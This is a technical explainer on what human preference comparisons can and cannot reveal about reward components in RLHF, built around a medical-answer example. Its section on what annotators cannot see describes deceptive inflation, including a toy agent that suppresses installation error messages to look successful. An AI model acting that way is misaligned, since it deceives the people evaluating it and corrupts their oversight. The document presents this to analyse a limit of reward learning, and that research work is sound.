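# Whether separate reward components can be recovered from human preference comparisons

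## Preference comparisons, reward models and what counts as a component

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output instead of on a reward that an engineer has written by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning a goal from qualitative feedback, such as which of two behaviours a person prefers. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. In language-model training, the judgement is usually a choice between two responses, and the person choosing weighs several things at once, such as whether the answer is right, whether it reads well and whether the writer seems to know the field. Training then uses a single number per response. Whether the separate considerations can be recovered from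 these choices depends largely on what such data could determine even if there were an unlimited amount of it.

### From choices to a score

A preference pair is two responses to one prompt and a label recording which one an annotator chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a current source because political positions change. The person preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these differences mattered.

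Annotators often indicate how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes scales running from "A much better" to "B much better". Early work at the AI company Anthropic used eight steps, with no option for a tie, but Anthropic, like others, still reduced the answers to a binary signal before training. Lambert also notes that the chosen response may be wrong, only less so than the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists other kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, numerical ratings and written critiques, but comparison labels remain the standard input to reward modelling. The usual justification is that judging which of two answers is better takes less effort than writing an ideal one. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), comparing answers is also often more reliable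 than assigning a number.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each response a single score. Developers usually make one from an existing language model by swapping the layer that predicts the next word for a layer that outputs one number. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open collection of human-labelled comparisons, describes reward models built in this way on a language model with 70 billion parameters. The link between scores and choices is commonly the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives as the usual description. It is the assumption that the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the difference of their rewards. Writing $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ for the rewards of responses A and B to the same prompt,

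$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a 50% probability that A is preferred. That probability rises to 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, and training lowers the average penalty over all pairs. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. Only differences between scores affect the penalty, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

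The reward model is then used to train the language model. The language model writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model is imperfect, developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues call the strength of this penalty τ. If the trade-off between score and penalty is solved exactly, training multiplies the odds of writing A rather than B by $e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\tau}$. With τ at 0.5, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same relation to train the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it has the same problem with components.

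RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training, which Lambert says also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of the preference labels come from AI systems, though he says the proportion is unknown for the latest models.

### A medical example

Suppose a clinician gives a language model a treatment guideline and asks a question that the guideline answers. Each response has three attributes, meaning properties that someone could score separately: faithfulness (agreement with the source), fluency, and domain competence. Let each run from 0 to 4, and suppose that the reward behind the annotators' choices is

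reward = 2 × faithfulness + 1 × fluency + 1 × competence.

The numbers 2, 1 and 1 are weights, which set how much reward one unit of each attribute adds. A component is the part of the total reward that one attribute contributes. Here are two responses to the same question. The first is accurate but clumsy, and the second is smooth but follows the guideline less closely.

| | Faithfulness | Fluency | Competence | Reward |
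|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Response B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Attribute difference (A minus B) | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |

The faithfulness component is 6 for response A and 4 for response B. A's total reward is 1 higher than B's, so an annotator picks A with probability 73%.

Suppose an annotator picks A over B. Someone who cared only about faithfulness, or only about competence, would probably also have picked A, while someone who cared only about fluency would probably have picked B. Because choices are probabilistic under the Bradley–Terry model, a single label can't rule out any of these annotators. It is one noisy draw that gives evidence about the total difference in reward between A and B.

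A reward model's last step is typically to multiply each number in the language model's internal summary of the text by a learned coefficient and add up the products. Liu and colleagues report that this summary contains 4,096 numbers in one 7-billion-parameter model and 8,192 in a 70-billion-parameter one. The products are components of the reward, but nothing in the fitting procedure makes any of them correspond to a quality such as faithfulness.

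One practical reason to separate the components is auditing. With the weights above, two points of fluency make up for one lost point of faithfulness, and a developer who sees only the totals 9 and 8 cannot see this. This is a current concern in medicine. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where clinicians put their own questions to two language models and choose between the answers, and it cautions that persuasive but incorrect answers could win too often.

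Another reason to separate components is that their weights can then be changed for a new use. In MedArena, presentation and clarity made up 60% of the reasons clinicians gave for their choices on questions about communicating with patients, while depth and detail made up 75% on documentation tasks. These percentages rest on few answers, but they suggest that one fixed set of weights would suit neither job well. Separate components also help predict choices involving kinds of response that were rare in the training data, such as faithful but badly written ones.

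### What unlimited data would settle

Now let an unlimited number of annotators, all with the same weights, compare A with B. The share choosing A settles at 73.1%, which fixes the reward difference at exactly 1. In terms of the unknown weights, that is a single equation:

faithfulness weight − 2 × fluency weight + competence weight = 1.

The true weights (2, 1, 1) satisfy this condition. So do (1, 0, 0), for an annotator who cares only about faithfulness, (0, 0, 1), for one who cares only about competence, and (0, −0.5, 0), for one who mildly dislikes fluent prose and is indifferent to everything else. We cannot distinguish these weights by collecting more labels on this pair.

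Explanations related in this way are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same choice probabilities on every pair the data could contain. A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data of that kind would reveal its value. For a statistical model, the textbook definition requires different parameter values to give different distributions (Basse and Bojinov, 2020, *A general theory of identification*). *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) extends the idea to any quantity calculated from the parameters, which is identifiable if it takes the same value in all observationally equivalent explanations. The extension matters here because usually some quantities are identifiable and others are not. With only the pair above, the combination on the left of the equation is identifiable, but none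 of the three weights is.

Identifiability also depends on the kind of data. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that gives each response an average reward and a spread, which represents disagreement about the response. Doubling every average and every spread does not change any choice probability, so comparisons alone cannot determine their values. The paper addresses this with a different kind of label, which places single responses relative to two fixed thresholds, and proves that this is enough.

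Estimation error is a separate problem, which more data reduces. If 100 annotators compare A with B, a typical 95% confidence interval for the reward difference is about 0.56 to 1.44. With 10,000 annotators, it narrows to about 0.96 to 1.04, but the comparison still gives only one equation for the reward difference.

The two problems can look alike from outside. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, took responses that already had scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated the preference labels from a reward of ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following. They then trained ordinary reward models on the text and the labels, without the scores. When the two attributes had a correlation of 0.6 in training, the models predicted 67.8% of choices correctly on new examples of the same kind, but only 59.7% on examples where the correlation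 was negative. That looks like a failure to separate the attributes in principle. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar class it as a statistical difficulty, since the attributes did sometimes come apart in training and unlimited data would have sufficed. (Some of the gap must have another source: with no correlation at all in training, accuracy still fell from 69.3% to 64.5%.)

Misspecification is a separate problem in which the model itself is wrong, so more data increases confidence in a wrong answer. Bradley–Terry requires one reward behind all the choices, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) calls a strong assumption, and pooling annotators can violate it. If three equal groups of annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this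 cycle. If all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives the answers equal scores and predicts 50% for each comparison, when the true majority is 67%. These scores are unique up to an added constant, but they match no annotator's preferences. Dong and Yu (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, treat such cycles as a basic obstacle to fitting one score to a mixed population.

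### Three questions that look like one

"Recovering the components" can mean at least three things, and a method that achieves one may not help with the others.

The most tractable version of the problem is finding the weights of attributes that someone has already measured. If every medical answer comes with scores for faithfulness, fluency and competence, the task is a logistic regression of choices on the differences in those scores. Wu and colleagues did this for the formatting of MedArena's answers, using standardised measures. They estimated a weight of 0.631 for bold text and −0.399 for lists, so clinicians tended to favour bold text and disfavour lists. Such weights reflect preferences for the attributes themselves only if the attributes vary separately and the list doesn't omit anything that affects choices and is correlated with a listed attribute. It also matters which users see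 which answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon more than other users do. A regression that pools them with lay users can misstate how much either group values jargon.

Finding the attributes themselves is harder. When nobody has scored them, the researcher must discover from the texts and choices alone that faithfulness, fluency and competence are the properties that matter. Existing guarantees require further assumptions. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) proves a result for data from several environments that differ only in features irrelevant to the reward. Even then, the method recovers the reward-relevant factors only up to an invertible transformation, meaning any recoding that can be undone. For example, faithfulness and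 fluency could be replaced by their sum and their difference, which contain the same information but are not attributes a clinician would recognise.

Annotators' actual reasons can also differ from the weights that describe their choices. An annotator who wants accuracy but has no time to open the guideline might take smooth prose as a sign of care. Her choices would put a large weight on fluency, and a regression that reports this weight would be correct about her choices but not about what she wanted. Given the guideline and ten more minutes, she might choose differently, but nothing in her original choices would show this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that many rewards can rationalise the same preferences, and that a learned reward does not measure welfare until it has a structural interpretation, roughly an account of how people's values produce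 their choices. Lambert raises a similar doubt about paid annotators, who may be following their instructions or their own values.

People can be asked why they prefer one response to another, but in MedArena, where giving a reason was optional, clinicians did so for only 153 of their 1,571 choices. A language model sorted the reasons, with about a third concerning depth and detail and about a fifth accuracy. The clinicians who gave reasons may not be typical, and a reason written after a choice may not be what led to it.

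## What comparisons determine about the total reward

Comparisons do not fully determine the total reward, even before it is split into components. In the medical example, unlimited labels determine that the difference between A and B is 1, but not that their totals are 9 and 8, because adding the same constant to both totals leaves every choice probability unchanged.

### Shifts, scale and links

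The unknown constant can be different for every prompt, because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response. Replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c$ is any function of the prompt alone, leaves every choice probability unchanged. A reward model might therefore score typical answers about dosage near 20 and typical answers about diet near 5, even if the dosage answers are no better. This does not affect training a language model on the scores, because training depends only on how responses to the same prompt compare. But a hospital that released every answer scoring above 10 would be relying on the arbitrary part of the score. Comparisons also cannot reveal a reward component that is equal for all responses to a prompt, such as one for how serious the question is, because it cancels out.

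The unit of reward is also a convention. Suppose annotators value responses on some scale $u$, and the log-odds of choosing A are $\beta\,(u(A) - u(B))$, where $\beta$ measures how consistently they choose. The choices determine only this product. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the noise. The usual convention sets $\beta$ to 1, so that reward is measured in units of choice noise. A second panel of clinicians with the same values but twice the consistency would pick A 88% of the time, and its fitted rewards would be twice as large, although it cares no more about any attribute. Ratios are safer to interpret, since a point of faithfulness is worth twice as much as a point of fluency for both panels.

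Even the ratio between two reward differences depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Under Bradley–Terry, preference shares of 73.1% and 95.3% correspond to reward differences of 1 and 3. If the noise followed a normal curve instead, the second difference would be about 2.7 times the first.

Without noise, choices would reveal even less. An annotator who always chose the option with the higher reward would pick A whether its reward was higher by 0.1 or by 10, so even unlimited data from her would give only a ranking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that noisy comparisons are therefore less ambiguous than noiseless ones. The result assumes unlimited data and Bradley–Terry noise, and they warn that many other kinds of noise do not reveal the size of reward differences in this way.

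The size of reward differences matters when outcomes are uncertain, but a ranking doesn't determine it. Suppose three answers are worth 9, 8 and 4. A language model that writes the best and the worst equally often averages 6.5, which is less than the 8 it would get by always writing the middle one. If the middle answer were worth 5, the ranking would be the same, but the mixture would be better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) notes that a binary choice gives only the direction of a preference, so in ordinary training the strength has to come from how the reward model generalises between comparisons.

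Determining which of two answers has the higher reward also requires a chain of comparisons linking them. Let C be a third answer to the guideline question, with a reward of 6. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the differences of 1 and 2 add up to 3, and the model predicts that 95% would choose A over C, though nobody has compared them. If annotators compare two further answers, D and E, only with each other, adding any constant to both rewards leaves the predictions for all compared pairs unchanged, so the data don't determine whether A is better than D. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) states that if a Bradley–Terry score fits the data and chains of comparisons connect all the responses, the score is unique up to one added constant.

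When each prompt has only two responses, comparisons on different prompts are linked mostly through the reward model. It scores every text by the same learned features, so a comparison on one prompt also affects the scores on others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of connectivity for this case. The measure is close to zero when the model can represent two rewards that nearly agree on all the compared pairs but disagree on the responses where the reward is meant to be used.

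They calculated connectivity for four public datasets, trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each, and tested all four models on general instruction-following. Two datasets that emphasise safety had low connectivity to the test (3.3 and 0.85, in units of 10⁻⁴), and their models reached accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third had connectivity of 15.1 and reached 78.4%, despite smaller reward differences between responses. Training data from the same source as the test did best, at 82.2%, with connectivity of 9.0 and the largest reward differences. Four datasets cannot isolate the effect of connectivity, and the test labels came from another reward model, but the results suggest that the choice of pairs matters as well as their number.

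### When no score fits the choices

All this assumes that some score lies behind the choices. Pukdee and colleagues begin instead with what they call the conditional preference distribution, which is defined whether or not such a score exists. For each prompt and each pair of responses that annotators compare, it gives the probability that they choose one over the other. Unlimited data would reveal all these probabilities, but a single score may not be able to reproduce them.

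Xing tests whether a score exists by checking loops of comparisons. A score exists only if the log-odds in every loop add up. For example, if they are 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C, they must be 3 for A over C. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry score always exists if, given the prompt, the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two separate distributions. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the chosen distribution to its probability under the rejected one. A developer can meet the condition by pairing answers from a good generator with answers from a poor one. Pukdee and colleagues treat chosen responses made by editing the rejected ones as a warning sign, but not a decisive one, since a score can also fit choices between dependent draws.

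Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model even when no score reproduces the true preference probabilities. The fit then converges to the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often annotators see them.

An example from Xing shows how misleading the projection can be. Three answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators compare each pair equally often, and the majority always prefers the better answer, but they find the difference between the second and third answers much easier to spot. If the log-odds of preferring the better answer are 2 for that pair and 0.4 for each of the other two, the best fit is as follows.

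| Comparison | Annotators choosing the first-named answer | Prediction of the best fit |
|---|---|---|
| First answer against second | 60% | 47% |
| First answer against third | 60% | 73% |
| Second answer against third | 88% | 75% |

The fitted model ranks the second answer highest, contradicting both the true rewards and a clear majority. If annotators saw the first pair twice as often as each of the others, the best fit would rank the first answer highest instead. So when the model is wrong, the fitted total depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to show.

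More data does not remove the prediction error that arises when no score can reproduce the choice probabilities. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of choice probabilities so that no score could reproduce them, without changing the projection. After 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to the projection, but the predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The average error was 2.8 points when a score could reproduce the probabilities.

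Departures in real data may be much milder than in the three-answer example. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. The part of the log-odds that does not add up around loops of models made up 4.2% of the total variation, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. This is enough to reject, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that one score per model explains the votes, but the best-fitting scores lose only about 0.003 bits of information per vote. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakens the evidence (p = 0.06). The votes also pool many users and prompts, so the misfit need not come from how any one person judges.

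### What annotators notice

A score that fits every choice may still differ from what annotators value. Xing models the gap with two extra quantities. Let $\Delta$ be the reward difference that annotators would report after taking everything relevant into account. The log-odds of their actual choice are then

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\beta \ge 0$ is attention, or how strongly the difference registers on this pair. The default $\eta$ is a pull towards one response for reasons unrelated to reward, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. Both can vary from pair to pair, unlike the single $\beta$ in the earlier discussion of scale.

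In the medical example, the log-odds of choosing A over B are 1. This could result from a true difference of 1, with full attention ($\beta = 1$) and no default. It could also result from a true difference of 4, mostly due to an error in B that few annotators notice, with attention of 0.25 and no default. Or annotators could prefer B by 1 on reflection, with full attention, but have a default of 2 towards A because of its layout. In all three cases, the expected share choosing A is 73.1%.

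Xing's proposition makes this general. For any rewards for the responses and any attention for each pair, setting each pair's default to $\eta = \ell - \beta\,\Delta$ reproduces every observed choice probability exactly. Without restrictions on attention and defaults, the labels therefore do not constrain the reward at all, not even which response is better. If defaults are ruled out, comparisons determine the order within each compared pair but not the size of the difference. Any rewards that agree with the majority on each compared pair, and are equal wherever the choices split evenly, still fit the data if attention on each pair is $\beta = \ell/\Delta$. A larger reward model or a Bayesian prior does not solve the problem, because whatever it adds beyond this comes from its own assumptions.

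The proposition allows attention and defaults to take a different value on every pair. If attention is the same everywhere and there are no defaults, the model reduces to ordinary Bradley–Terry. Restrictions between these two extremes can also be reasonable. For example, a developer who randomises which answer appears first can estimate a default towards the first position and subtract it.

A default attached to a property of the response is harder to remove. If annotators drift towards fluent text without valuing it, and this pull grows steadily with fluency, their choices remain consistent around every loop of comparisons and the fitted score includes the pull. The fluency component in the medical example might therefore be partly or wholly a default, and this could not be detected from the labels.

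Some evidence from studies of perception, rather than preference, suggests that attention differs between people. Xing re-analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, where the experimenter knew the true difference. The effect of a given difference on the log-odds varied sixfold between participants, but this variation reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention.

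Lower attention increases the number of labels needed to tell which response is better, even when the attention level $\beta$ is known. When the responses differ only slightly, the minimum number grows in proportion to $1/\beta^2$, so attention of 0.25 requires about 16 times as many labels as attention of 1. An even split between two medical answers is also ambiguous, because the answers may be equally good or one may contain a serious error that nobody caught.

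### What annotators cannot see

A more careful annotator might notice a difference that an inattentive one misses, but sometimes annotators cannot see the relevant facts at all. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models people who compare an AI system's behaviour after seeing only part of it. Each person forms a belief about the hidden part, calculates the expected reward given that belief, and chooses with the usual Bradley–Terry noise. If what the person sees is a fixed function of what happened, standard training recovers that expected reward, up to a constant. The paper considers sequences of actions, of which a single response is the simplest case.

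The hurried annotator in the previous section was in this position and took smooth prose as a sign of care. Suppose none of the clinicians comparing the medical answers has the guideline. They still give faithfulness a weight of 2, but they estimate each answer's faithfulness as 1 + ½ × its fluency.

| | True faithfulness | Guessed faithfulness | Fluency | Competence | True reward | Perceived reward |
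|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Response B | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

Annotators now choose B 95% of the time. Substituting the guess into the reward formula gives

perceived reward = 2 + 2 × fluency + 1 × competence.

The annotators' choices do not depend on true faithfulness, so unlimited data of this kind would give it a weight of zero and double the weight of fluency, even though faithfulness is what the annotators care about most. Giving the reward model the guideline would not help, because it would still have to predict the same choices.

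A language model trained on this score would learn to write more smoothly but less accurately. Lang and colleagues call training deceptive inflation when it raises apparent reward while making people overestimate the result more than they otherwise would. In one of their toy examples, a software agent suppresses the error messages from a failed installation. If the person reading the log rarely suspects this, training favours hiding the errors.

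Researchers who know how annotators guess can sometimes correct for it. With the rule above, the choices determine only that the competence weight is 1 and that the fluency weight plus half the faithfulness weight is 2. In the order faithfulness, fluency, competence, the true weights are (2, 1, 1), but (4, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1) fit the choices equally well. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, even when the annotators' beliefs are fully known, their choices cannot distinguish two rewards whose difference, apart from a constant, averages to zero under those beliefs. In three of four small simulated cases, modelling the beliefs led to the best behaviour where ordinary training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. In the medical example, a panel with the same values and the guideline open would resolve the ambiguity, because its choices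 would depend directly on faithfulness.

### When the total is enough

Whether any of this ambiguity does harm depends on what someone wants to do with the reward. Skalse and colleagues turn this into a precise condition. Treat the data source as a function $f$, where $f(r)$ is the unlimited data that reward $r$ would produce. All rewards with the same $f(r)$ are equivalent as far as the data go. Treat the intended use as another function $g$, where $g(r)$ is the result of using $r$. The data are sufficient for that use if, for any two rewards,

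$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(r_1) = g(r_2)$$

In words, rewards that the data cannot tell apart must all lead to the same result.

Most of the theorems in the paper concern trajectories, which are sequences of steps whose rewards add up, and much of the ambiguity it describes comes from moving reward between steps. That ambiguity does not arise when a response receives a single score. Comparisons still leave a constant for each prompt undetermined, and they place no constraint on the rewards of responses that no comparison reaches. Knox and colleagues argue that people judge part of a trajectory by how far it falls short of the best available behaviour, not by the reward collected so far. The two accounts predict the same choices between complete trajectories that have the same starting point and no randomness in what follows each action. Complete responses to one prompt meet these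 conditions, so the dispute does not affect them.

If Bradley–Terry holds and annotators see and notice what matters, the condition gives these results for single responses.

| Intended use | What it requires | Do comparisons supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses like those compared | Order within a prompt | Yes |
| Training a language model with a drift penalty | Reward differences within a prompt | Yes, while it writes responses like those compared |
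| One score threshold for all prompts | A common zero point | No |
| Auditing what the score rewards | The components | Not from the total alone |
| Changing the weights for a new task | The components | Not from the total alone |
| Scoring new combinations of attributes | Rewards outside the compared range | Only with further assumptions |

The unit of reward is not a problem in the second row, because a developer can compensate for it by adjusting the strength of the drift penalty. Doubling both the reward and the penalty strength leaves the trained model unchanged.

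The total reward alone is not enough to work out a new total when the weights change. Suppose a hospital wants faithfulness to count double. If 6 of response A's 9 points come from faithfulness, its new total should be 15, but if only 3 do, it should be 12. The original total is 9 in both cases, so it can't determine which new total is right. Recovering the split requires at least scores for the individual attributes.

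Even someone who needs only the total reward can get wrong totals for new combinations of component scores. If fluency and competence always had equal scores in the compared responses, weights of (2, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 0) would give identical totals on all of them. But for a fluent answer by a writer who does not know the field, with scores of 2 on the first component, 4 on fluency and 0 on competence, the totals would be 8 and 12. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that when a reward is used in a very different environment, the result depends mostly on the learning method's built-in tendencies.

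### Choosing against every reward that fits

When several rewards fit the data, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the action or estimate with the smallest worst-case loss over all of them. To estimate a single number, a developer would find the lowest and highest values consistent with the data and report the midpoint. The error is then at most half the distance between those two values. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods instead pick one reward that fits the data and proceed as if it were true.

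If each weight is known to lie between 0 and 3, unlimited labels on the single pair A and B add only the equation from the previous section, faithfulness weight − 2 × fluency weight + competence weight = 1. A new pair whose attribute differences are exactly twice those of A and B must have a reward difference of 2, so the worst-case error is zero. For a pair that differs only by one point of faithfulness, the reward difference could be anything from 0 to 3. The robust estimate is 1.5, with an error of up to 1.5, which is no better than with no labels. The robust method makes this uncertainty visible, whereas a fitted reward model would output only a single number.

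Lazzati and Metelli found a similar result in a simulation. They used six pieces of feedback to estimate how strongly a simulated person preferred one driving policy to another. The true value was 0.39, and the values consistent with the feedback ran from −0.62 to 1.02. Because that range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback did not determine which policy the person preferred. The robust estimate was 0.20, with a worst-case error of 0.82, half the 1.64 possible with an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback.

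This protection covers plausible and far-fetched rewards equally, so it may give up a good deal of expected performance to avoid an unlikely loss. The calculation can also be hard, and Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm covers only one family of problems. If the worst case is still too bad, Lazzati and Metelli advise collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee.

The guarantee also requires the true reward to be in the set. A set built on the assumption that clinicians can judge faithfulness may exclude the true reward if they can't. Treating attention and defaults as unknown on every pair avoids that mistake, but by Xing's proposition every reward then fits the comparisons, and the worst case is no better than without any labels.

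## Recovering the weights of components that have been measured

Scores for the individual attributes make it possible to look for the weights themselves. Suppose someone has scored every medical answer for faithfulness, fluency and competence, for now without error, and the reward is a weighted sum of the three scores. Write $w$ for the unknown weights and $d$ for the attribute difference of a pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

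$$w \cdot d = w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + w_3 d_3$$

where 1, 2 and 3 stand for faithfulness, fluency and competence. The model is much older than RLHF. According to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), Springall proposed in 1973 that a competitor's ability is a linear combination of features, and Böckenholt treated Bradley–Terry as a special kind of logistic regression in 1988.

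### When only one set of weights fits

Each compared pair gives one linear equation in the weights. Two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$ fit equally well if $(w - w') \cdot d = 0$ for every attribute difference $d$ in the data. The weights are therefore identifiable exactly when the observed differences span all the attribute dimensions, meaning that scaling and adding them can produce any difference, including one point of a single attribute. Bower and Balzano (2020) prove in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* that this condition is necessary and sufficient.

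Three attributes require at least three pairs, but three may not be enough. In the table below, the annotators' true weights are (2, 1, 1), and the data contain only the first three pairs.

| Attribute difference (faithfulness, fluency, competence) | Log-odds with weights (2, 1, 1) | Log-odds with weights (2, 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
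| (0, 1, 0), not in the data | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2, −2), not in the data | 0 | 4 |

The third difference is the first minus the second, so its equation adds no information. Weights of (2, 1 + t, 1 − t) fit all three pairs exactly for any value of t, because fluency and competence differ by the same amount in every pair and only the sum of their weights affects the fit. Comparing two answers that differ only by one point of fluency would determine t. Annotators would choose the more fluent answer with log-odds of 1, so 1 + t = 1 and t = 0.

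Without that fourth pair, a developer might choose t = 1, which gives (2, 2, 0). In the last row, one answer is two points more fluent and two points less competent than the other. Annotators would split evenly, but the fitted weights give log-odds of 4, predicting that 98% would choose the more fluent answer.

When the condition fails, some quantities are still identifiable. The first three pairs determine that the faithfulness weight is 2 and that the other two weights add up to 2. They also determine the prediction for any new pair in which fluency and competence change by equal amounts. In general, the data determine the log-odds for any difference that is a linear combination of the observed differences.

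Outside assumptions can narrow the possibilities. If no weight is negative, t must lie between −1 and 1, so the fluency weight is between 0 and 2. Knowing that the weights sum to 4 doesn't help here, because they sum to 4 for every value of t.

A prior can make the answer look more certain than it is. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer a user's weights from her choices and use them to merge language models, each trained to do well on one attribute. They prove that the comparisons carry no direct information about directions in weight space outside the span of the observed differences. In those directions the estimate depends on the prior, and their prior treats all attributes alike. Given only the first three pairs above, their method would return equal weights for fluency and competence, whether the true weights were (2, 1, 1) or (2, 2, 0). The usual penalty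 on large weights in logistic regression would do the same, because the sum of squared weights is smallest at t = 0. A developer who looks only at the output would see one set of weights and no warning, so it is worth checking the rank of the matrix of attribute differences before fitting.

The weight of faithfulness can't be recovered if every response also has a free term to capture whatever the attributes leave out. A response has the same faithfulness in every comparison, so its free term can reproduce any contribution that faithfulness makes. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) describes a model with both free terms and covariates, whose weights are identifiable if a matrix containing both the comparison links and the covariate differences has the highest possible rank. This condition can be met when a covariate changes from one comparison to the next, such as whether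 a response appears first.

The weights also depend on the units of the scores. If a developer rescored fluency from 0 to 8 instead of 0 to 4, its weight would halve, even though the annotators' preferences had not changed. Shen and colleagues put their attributes on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation. Each weight then measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the attribute. Because the standard deviation depends on the responses used for scaling, a different set of responses could change which attribute looks most important.

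### Attributes that nearly move together

Real data seldom fail the spanning condition exactly, but they can come close, and then the weights are identifiable but very imprecise. Take two attributes, and approximate the logistic regression by a linear one with constant noise. If the attribute differences have correlation ρ, the variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

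compared with uncorrelated differences. The factor is about 1.7 at ρ = 0.63, 5.3 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. Since the variance falls in proportion to the number of labels, a correlation of 0.99 means that about 50 times as many labels are necessary for the same precision.

Almost all of this uncertainty concerns how the total effect divides between the two attributes. If the differences in the two attributes have the same spread and a correlation of 0.99, the variance of the sum of the two weights is about half what it would be without correlation, but the variance of the difference between the weights is 100 times what it would be. The estimates tend to err in opposite directions, with too much weight on fluency and too little on competence, or the reverse. Predictions for pairs like those in the data can still be good.

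Whether the weights can be recovered depends on the correlation between the score differences within each compared pair, not between the scores themselves. Suppose easy questions get answers that are both more fluent and more competent, and this shared effect makes up 90% of the variation in each score. If the rest varies independently, the scores have a correlation of 0.9. But annotators compare answers to the same question, so the shared effect cancels and the differences are uncorrelated. Conversely, technical questions might get more competent but less fluent answers than simple questions, while the better answer to any one question is ahead by the same amount on both attributes. These two effects can offset each other, so that the scores are uncorrelated but the differences have a correlation of 1 and the weights are not identifiable.

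With more than two attributes, the error in the weights depends on more than the correlations between pairs of attributes. Bower and Balzano's bound on this error grows as the smallest eigenvalue of the average matrix $d\,d^\top$ shrinks. This eigenvalue measures how much the differences vary in the direction where they vary least, and it is zero when the weights are not identifiable. The bound also grows exponentially with the largest reward difference. When nearly everyone chooses the same response, a small error in the estimated share causes a large error in the log-odds. In the medical example, a label on a pair where 95% of annotators agree carries less than a fifth of the information of a label on an evenly split pair with the same attribute difference.

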